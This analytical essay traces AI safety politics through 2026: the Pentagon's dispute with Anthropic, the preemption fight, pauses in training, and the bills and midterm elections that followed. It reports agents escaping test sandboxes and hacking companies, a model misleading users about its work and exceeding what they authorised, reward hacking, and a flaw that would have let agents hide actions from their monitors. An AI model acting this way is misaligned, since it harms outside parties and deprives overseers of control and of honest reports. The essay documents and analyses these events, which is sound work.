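The opponents' strongest argument is that the elected president commands the military, so he, rather than Amodei, should decide how it uses AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, speaking for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects when a supplier that the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that Anthropic might well draw "new red lines" later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). These concerns are a good reason to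 buy from another supplier, but not to make contractors stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

Opponents of state AI laws argue that AI crosses state lines and that a start-up can't follow fifty sets of rules. Many safety advocates would also prefer one national standard. But the 2025 budget clause contained no federal safety rules to replace the state rules it would have suspended.

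They also argue that China will not slow down, so a rule that delays American companies is dangerous. The administration weakened this argument when it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200 chip and then cut off Britain and every other ally from the best American model. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, pointed out the contradiction on the day of the ban.

Some critics use the advocates' own warnings against them. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a weapon, eventually "a government takes you at your word". According to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, the America First Policy Institute cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier AI in November to support the Pentagon in court. But Trump's officials can't easily rely on the warnings and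 also dismiss them. Sacks called them fear-mongering in October 2025, and in June 2026 Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models as a threat to national security.

### Did the advocates provoke the backlash?

The 2024 election is enough to explain the revocation of Biden's AI order. Trump cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders the same day, most of which had nothing to do with AI, and the Republican platform's complaint about leftwing ideas fits the AI order's civil rights sections better than its reporting threshold. Safety policy may have had some effect on the election. Andreessen said afterwards that Biden officials had told him in meetings in 2024 that the government would let only a few companies build advanced AI, and that this helped persuade him to support Trump. No record of those meetings is public.

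Industry money explains much of the campaign for preemption. For the 2024 elections, the cryptocurrency industry had built a super PAC similar to Leading the Future without an AI safety movement to provoke it, and technology companies had long opposed state privacy rules. But advocates did influence the choice of targets. Leading the Future's first target was the author of a law about catastrophic risk. A draft of Trump's December order, leaked in November, criticised SB 53 for relying on speculative fears, but the signed version named only Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which came from a different movement.

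China policy explains less of the opposition than the speeches suggest, because Trump loosened the chip controls that safety advocates and China hawks both wanted. Concern about China mattered more in June, when Lutnick's letter cited the risk of Chinese or Russian military intelligence using the models. Semafor reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected someone in China had already gained access, but it could not establish the basis for their suspicion.

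After Vance's Paris speech, Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that the movement's strategy was to blame as well as the election. In his account, advocates had won in 2023 by being the first experts to explain AI to politicians. Once politicians had formed their own views, the movement had neither a large body of voters nor a committed party behind it. Republicans associated it with Biden, and Democrats did little to defend it. He warned that winning state laws would make this worse. The 99–1 vote suggests that he underrated the states, whose officials defended their own powers whatever they thought of AI safety. His diagnosis fits the revocation better, since few Democrats protested.

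Fear of AI alone did not get a company punished. Altman and Demis Hassabis signed the same 2023 statement on extinction as Amodei, and Musk supported SB 1047, but their companies accepted the Pentagon's terms and kept its business. Hegseth punished Anthropic, which had publicly refused them. The June restriction is harder to explain. Sacks denied that it was related to the Pentagon dispute, and officials said that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. Anthropic then had both the strongest model and the worst relations with the White House, so either could have been the reason.

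## July–December 2026: Agent break-ins, calls to slow down and paused training

On 21 July 2026, three weeks after the government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI had been testing how well these agents could hack, and they escaped from the test environment and attacked the company while trying to do better on the test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services.

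Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during three tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but somebody had left it open by mistake. On 4 August the British AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Meta and Google also disclosed unauthorised access by their models. Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

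### The staff letter

On 28 July employees of the main AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that the companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has a way to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop one.

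The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, though many headlines implied they had. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that this let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes their differing views. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

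*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of signatures on the letter's first day, and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Some of them had enough power to slow their own companies, and they explained why they thought their companies couldn't slow down alone.

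Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter. OpenAI, which had subpoenaed Encode a year earlier, now agreed with the letter's aim. Sam Altman said in a podcast interview that day that companies might have to pace AI development so that society had time to protect itself (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

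Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic about six weeks later, accusing it and OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself. He also wrote that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more viable. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, counted about 175 million views of his post and 27 members of Congress who shared it. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked 22nd of 39 issues. Mowshowitz, who quotes the poll, calls the resignation a tipping point. Other researchers also resigned, including Robert O'Callahan, who left Google because he did not want to help design chips that would make AI faster and cheaper.

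Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, a few days after Coxon's post. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar motives could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

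Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI from that year's weak models. He now thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His argument about 2023 is stronger against a pause for research than against a pause for policymaking, since governments could have used the extra time to write laws and train inspectors.

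He proposed three steps:

- Each company would give a permanent team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

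Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, so the essay did not oblige it to delay anything. Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to slow down and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. He added that pacing had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Demis Hassabis also supported the essay. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but then said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Trump and the Chinese government rejected a slowdown.

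Altman's promise is one of the quickest known cases of a company copying a rival's safety commitment. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz credits both companies with letting evaluators in but says neither gives them the full access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei called for a law making the evaluators compulsory, along with risk assessments, outside testing, and safety standards tied to a model's abilities. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence,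 according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. His criticism appears in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### What stopped and what resumed

OpenAI and Anthropic decided on all the pauses in the table themselves, and didn't credit any person or team in their announcements. Four of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

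| Company | What stopped | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use the internet | From July, immediately after the attack | Resumed one by one under tighter controls |
| OpenAI | Work on its next model, Astra, that did not meet new security rules | From 7 August | OpenAI released Astra in September |
| OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Resumed |
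| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI | RL and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, shelved on 28 September | Shelved; OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models | August | Resumed |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks in August | Most had resumed by 31 August |
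| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November 2026 to January 2027 | Still delayed |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced on 30 November | On hold until it detects misuse better |

OpenAI paused frontier model training in September because an agent in training had used a configuration error to reach the internet and question a public chatbot. During the pause, OpenAI had other agents try to break out of its research systems. They escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

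OpenAI said that shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate decision. The model wrote better than its predecessor and was less likely to give up on hard tasks, but it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and it went beyond what they had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar" on either point (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). This is the clearest public case of a company cancelling a planned release because of a model's own behaviour. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve it, since customers don't want software that lies about its work.

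Anthropic's pretraining delay will last at least six weeks, and the company says it will extend the delay if its security and alignment aren't good enough by January. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic is also testing a rule that it must wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to make future models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, and that more than a hundred others are following.

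*Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will be able to check when pretraining starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The newsletter still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company told investors about the delay in its 26 October share prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

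### How much of this was influence

The break-ins are the best explanation for OpenAI's first pauses. OpenAI stopped the riskiest research runs immediately after learning of the attack, a week before the staff letter and more than a month before the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. Any company whose software had just attacked an outside party might have done the same. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for the August pauses, the attack and early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

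That rule came from safety staff, and it seems to have made a difference. The framework required safeguards during the development of a model at that level, and OpenAI tightened its controls on 7 August, the day it concluded that Astra might be one. The Hugging Face attack alone doesn't explain the extra restrictions on Astra, which had taken no part in it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says this could be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI might have imposed some limits anyway, since it was already worried about its research systems.

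OpenAI also gave safety staff more power over daily work. If its monitoring flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to confirm it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it checks.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in February the company threw away three days of Mythos's training because the model was learning to fool its reward system. In April it stopped all changes to its RL tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. All this happened before the July disclosures, so the incidents can't have caused it.

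Anthropic then tested what might happen without this kind of care. Researchers trained a model on 80 real tasks that it could cheat on and put it into simulations based on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated companies. Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. This comparison is the best evidence from 2026 that safety staff changed how a model behaves, but it probably exaggerates the benefit because Anthropic ran the experiment itself and chose tasks it knew were flawed.

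Legal exposure probably had more effect in the autumn. By the end of September OpenAI faced a subpoena from California, a federal investigation and a Senate hearing on rogue agents, and Florida had been suing it since June. California's subpoena and the hearing came too late to cause the August pauses, though OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen trouble without them. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so it has good reason to avoid another incident. Security also has commercial value. Anthropic said in its prospectus that the pretraining delay was meant to protect the next model's weights from theft, and a company worth $1.5 trillion would want that whatever it thought about the risk of extinction.

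The pretraining delay is still the strongest evidence of the Anthropic founders' influence. Amodei says that no safety incident caused it, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A company with ordinary managers might have improved its security while training the model. But only Anthropic knows whether it was otherwise ready to start training.

Outside investigators had most influence on what the companies know about their own systems. Amodei linked to METR's report when he described the attacking agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". In a pilot review, METR and Redwood found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from its monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

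### The charge of coordination

The Stanford Review claims that effective altruists exploited the Hugging Face attack in a planned campaign to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. It traces links between the people behind the staff letter, the investigation, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Page Hedley of Guidelight used to work for Longview Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund funds Encode and Redwood. METR grew out of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Christiano once shared a house with Amodei.

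Many of these links are real, and some have appeared in earlier accounts of the movement. But the Review misstates what the letter asked for. It says that 1,300 employees signed the letter on 28 July and called on the government to slow AI down. The Next Web counted 1,134 signatories that day, and the letter asks only for the means to slow AI down. The Review also says that Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, when its leader is Max Tegmark. It mentions Steven Adler's time at a small institute that studies progress but omits his years at OpenAI, which better explain how he knew people who might sign.

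The Review reports that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his post, and that his account was less than a week old and had no followers. Nathan Calvin of Encode and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo shared the post within 15 minutes. These times come from the Review's own reporting. If they are right, Coxon planned his announcement with a newspaper, and some advocates probably knew about it in advance. People who leave a company in protest often arrange interviews beforehand, and that doesn't make their complaint less sincere.

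Planning an announcement is a much smaller undertaking than planning a sequence of events. The sequence began when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, in what the Review itself calls a standalone incident. It ended with endorsements from Altman and Musk, who had been on opposite sides of a trial that spring. Coxon accused Anthropic, whose chief executive supposedly benefited. Mowshowitz makes a related point against people who call the warnings marketing, saying that companies discourage current staff from discussing the danger and that the most worried employees feel they have to resign to speak.

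The shared backgrounds would also be expected without a plan, so they are little evidence of one. A few donors have paid for most AI safety work since 2017, so almost anyone qualified to investigate a rogue agent has worked with those donors' grantees. Messages or drafts from before 21 July that discussed using an incident in this way would be much better evidence, but the Review published none.

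Still, the overlap is a fair reason to question how independent the outside checks are. METR investigated the attack, and Amodei used its findings to argue for embedded evaluators, naming METR as an example. Its staff could be honest and still share the companies' blind spots, so adding a government inspector or a group with different funding would help.

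## September–December 2026: The White House campaign, new bills and the elections

Within three days of Amodei's September essay on pacing AI, Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism by name. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax, as Scribner reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026).

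### The campaign against effective altruism

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, called the ideology of effective altruism dangerous and "pretty dystopian". Hegseth called the movement "defective altruism". David Sacks argued that organisations linked to it belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for rules that would handicap the United States. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*.

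*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) gives the most likely motive. The administration feared that regulation would help China and that a slowdown would sink the stock market, and attacking a small movement was a way to discredit a much more widespread worry about AI before it led to legislation. Effective altruists are easy to caricature. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70 per cent leaned left, about 69 per cent were men, and the average age was 32.

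*Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial carried by the Hindustan Times, complains that opponents of AI doomerism "find it easier to play the nerd than the ball". That seems fair, since Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all backed Amodei's essay by then, and none of them is an effective altruist.

The memo about Amodei began circulating in the White House in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it and reported on it first, say its author was a Trump political adviser who doesn't work for the White House. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) calls it "a White House memo", which suggests that officials wrote it. Both accounts quote the phrase "shrimp over families", so they are describing the same memo. The adviser wrote it with Trump in mind, but nobody has shown that the White House commissioned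 or adopted it.

The adviser accused effective altruists of preferring foreigners to citizens, hypothetical future people to the living, and possible machine minds to Americans. The memo also mentioned abortion and veganism, without connecting either to Amodei. It called his family's ties to the movement "The Anthropic knot". Most of those ties are real, but they don't show that he shares every view the adviser listed.

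Amodei still had access to Trump after the memo. On 27 September, three days after Axios published its story, Trump hosted him for a private dinner at the White House, their first meeting alone, according to *Velešef Anthropica vendarle na večerji pri Trumpu v Beli hiši*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo based on another Axios report. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against such a meeting because Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president.

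The campaign doesn't seem to have calmed the public either. In a Politico poll from around that time, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and Forlini thinks anti-AI feeling grew after the campaign began. But Coxon's resignation and the reports of agents breaking into other companies were in the news during the same weeks, so the campaign may have made no difference.

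Effective altruists mostly treated the attention as free publicity. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement was "on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at its October conference in New York. He also said that global health had for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI had. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 argument inspired the movement, writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. The Economist reads the attacks as a sign of the movement's influence, but strictly they are evidence only that officials believe it has influence, and officials who want an enemy have reason to exaggerate its power.

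### The accord, the Force and the talks with China

Two days after the dinner, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Altman, Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety and leaves room for regulation later. It is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry.

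There is good evidence that Amodei had access to the president just before the signing, but much weaker evidence that he changed the text. The provision for outside auditors resembles the first step in his essay, published 17 days earlier, but outside audits were already in the bills before Congress. Trump also had other reasons to want an agreement, with an election five weeks away and voters alarmed by the break-ins. No draft of the accord is public. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so the accord committed them to less than they had offered.

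The agreement with China also resembles a proposal in Amodei's essay that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Axios reported that after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and China agreed on 25 September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The channel doesn't limit what either country builds, and both had rejected a slowdown. Altman, Zuckerberg and Pichai attended the state dinner for Xi, but Amodei did not, reportedly because of a scheduling conflict. There is no public evidence that any safety advocate helped negotiate the dialogue.

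On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. Advocates had wanted the White House to take superintelligence seriously, but Clayton, a lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, has no known ties to the AI safety movement.

### What the bills would require

Only Congress could make promises like those in the accord binding on every company, and by early December it had passed none of the main proposals.

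| Proposal | Main duty | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Publish plans for severe risks, report incidents, submit to outside verifiers | In a House committee; its Democratic co-author was rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Stay able to stop an AI system | Proposed in the House |
| Senate draft (Klobuchar, Thune and Cruz) | Take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm, and prove it on request | Talks stalled in September; still a draft in November |
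| Sanders–Casar bill | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development, under a new federal agency | Proposed; far more ambitious than the others |
| Anthropic's draft | Test models, publish safety plans, report incidents, admit registered evaluators | Shared privately with members of Congress |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes terms that build on California's SB 53. Like SB 53, the draft put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It added licensed auditors who would check each company every six months, and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that ignored its own safety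 plan for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The draft also offered the government's testing centre $300 million over three years, about ten times what Congress gives it now.

In return, for three years states would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The audit and transparency duties would also lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. This would be a reasonable bargain for safety advocates if Congress kept the audits, but a poor one if amendments removed them and left the ban on state laws.

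Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. They had released the draft in June, so the attack can't have inspired it. Fathom (2026), an AI governance non-profit, says it developed the bill's system of competing private verifiers, which the government would license and could disqualify. Its claim to have influenced the bill's wording is plausible, but it comes from Fathom's own press release. Fathom still wanted the government to be able to step in earlier, before a catastrophe was imminent.

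Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), by 1 December Trahan was instead reworking the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI, the main danger raised in the July staff letter.

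The idea behind the AI Kill Switch Act goes back at least to SB 1047. Members of both parties took it up after the summer's break-ins.

### Why the Senate talks stalled

The Senate draft had the most powerful sponsors. On 30 July Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said that she and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold 2026) links the September push to Coxon's resignation. His resignation may have sped up the talks, but they were under way well before he quit.

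Negotiators considered a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled. Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated and that the two parties had not agreed on a text (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

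Anthropic may have been part of the reason. According to Newsquawk, a financial news service, the Washington newsletter Punchbowl reported that disagreements with the company had put a nearly finished deal on hold. The sources were anonymous, and Newsquawk's summary did not explain the disagreements. Anthropic's own draft bill suggests one possibility.

Under that draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in losses. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, and only after persuading a federal judge in Washington. No known incident has come near those thresholds.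 Under these rules, Lutnick probably could not have cut off Fable and Mythos with a letter, as he did in June.

Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, given how officials had treated it. But it had also weakened SB 1047, and it was again asking for stricter rules than most of its rivals wanted and looser ones than some legislators proposed. If the Punchbowl report is right, the most influential safety advocates in the industry helped delay a federal safety law backed by the Senate's Republican leader.

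The rules for evaluators are also unsettled. In the LessWrong post *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) reports hearing from people involved in drafting that some versions would license only for-profit verifiers, restrict the hiring of former AI company staff, or exclude groups with money from funders linked to AI companies. The last rule might bar any group that Coefficient Giving supports, because its funder Dustin Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. The post gives no names or documents, so others cannot check these claims. Such rules would address a fair complaint about how closely evaluators and AI companies are connected, but would exclude some of the people best able to investigate the next break-in.

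### The November elections

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Public First, a network of political committees that favours stricter AI rules and has received money from Amodei and other safety advocates, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won. Leading the Future, a network that favours looser rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published the figures.

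That makes 59 per cent for Public First and 85 per cent for Leading the Future, but the comparison means little because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, combined the spending of AI and cryptocurrency groups and found that the side they backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Most of the money on the losing side came from cryptocurrency groups and went to one Senate race in Ohio, so her result is also an imperfect guide to how the AI groups did.

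Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House. So did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, though that law addresses discrimination, not catastrophe. Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, lost his Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, so money alone doesn't explain the defeat.

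The Bores race also hurt the winners. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after many of the company's employees objected. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again. Some of the group's successful candidates have since disagreed with its donors. Byron Donalds, whom it supported with more than $2 million of advertising, won the governorship of Florida and endorsed state AI rules that the donors oppose.

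### How much of the vote was about AI safety

In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That question combined the two subjects, so a voter angry about a data centre next door, one who feared losing a job and one who feared extinction could all have given the same answer.

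The evidence that AI issues moved votes is strongest for data centres. Forty-three cities voted to restrict them, though such local votes are more about electricity, water and land than about rogue agents. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. The evidence on jobs is weaker. Candidates talked about AI and inequality, and the law firm lists displaced workers among the concerns facing the new Congress, but neither shows how many votes the issue moved.

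The national swing to the Democrats explains much of the outcome. They gained a Senate seat in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000, and another in Texas, where White lists no AI money. They also took six governorships. Both sides of the AI debate backed Republicans who lost. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent about $4.1 million on Darline Graham, who lost a normally safe Republican seat. In Alabama, Public First had put $960,000 into Rhett Marques's primary, and he lost the general election in a district redrawn in his party's favour.

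Even so, it had become normal for politicians to mention the fear of losing control of AI. Jon Ossoff, re-elected to the Senate from Georgia, used his victory speech to mock "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning of extinction. William Lawrence of Michigan won a House seat by opposing local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. In an AP-NORC poll from September, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Advocates have a much larger public than they had in 2023, but its members want several different things, and a law on electricity prices might satisfy many of them.

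Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to pass a safety law, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. Cruz said after the election that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose three co-chairs include a Republican.

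Democrats also disagree among themselves. Some want a special committee on AI, but the incoming heads of existing committees don't want to lose control of the subject. Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, while most other bills would let companies build it under supervision. Congress also hasn't decided whether a federal law should replace state laws, and disagreement over that question defeated earlier attempts to pass one.

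Congress may act sooner on chip controls. In November House Republicans released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, and members of both parties tried to add stricter limits to the annual defence bill. Safety advocates have wanted such limits since 2019, but the latest attempt gained momentum mainly because of a scandal over Nvidia's links with China.

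## The tally in December 2026 and what it changed

In 2015, people who feared advanced AI had Google's promise of a board for DeepMind, a newly announced laboratory, and about $7 million in research grants. By December 2026, they ran one of the most valuable companies in the world, worked in two government institutes, and had helped write laws in California and New York. The table compares six levers at five dates. The last column shows the furthest of the four steps that each lever ever reached, even if it later lost ground.

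| Lever | End of 2015 | End of 2018 | End of 2022 | End of 2024 | December 2026 | Highest step reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies founded by people who feared AI | DeepMind (owned by Google), OpenAI | The same two | Those two and Anthropic | Those three, xAI and Safe Superintelligence | The same five; Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion | Changing the outcome, for better or worse |
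| Board power | DeepMind's ethics board, which met once | Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI | Toner and McCauley at OpenAI | Both OpenAI seats lost; Anthropic's trust in place | Trust alone picks 3 of Anthropic's 7 directors; an OpenAI committee can stop a release | Changing the decision, for five days in 2023 |
| Safety teams | No published count | A new team at OpenAI applying human feedback to language models | Teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | About 14 of OpenAI's 30 AGI safety staff had left | Teams at most large developers; OpenAI's are expected to stop activity they can't clear in 30 minutes | Changing the decision |
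| Government institutes | None | None | None | Britain's, begun with £100 million; America's, on $10 million a year | Britain's, on about $85 million a year; America's, on $10 million plus a loan, with under a third of the staff | Changing the decision, on safeguards |
| Laws and rules in force | None | None | American chip controls on China | Chip controls; Biden's reporting order; EU duties agreed but not yet binding | SB 53; EU duties backed by fines; looser chip controls | Changing the decision |
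| Yearly grants | About $7 million, in one round | No count; the field spent about $9 million in 2017 | At least $32 million, from FTX's fund alone | About $181 million, from two funders | About $1.8 billion expected | Changing the decision, through people the grants trained |

The grants row combines counts that different people made by different methods, and the 2026 figure is a forecast that includes some money twice, so the apparent 250-fold growth since 2015 is too high. But by the *AI safety funder bulletin*'s method, grants will have more than tripled between 2025 and 2026.

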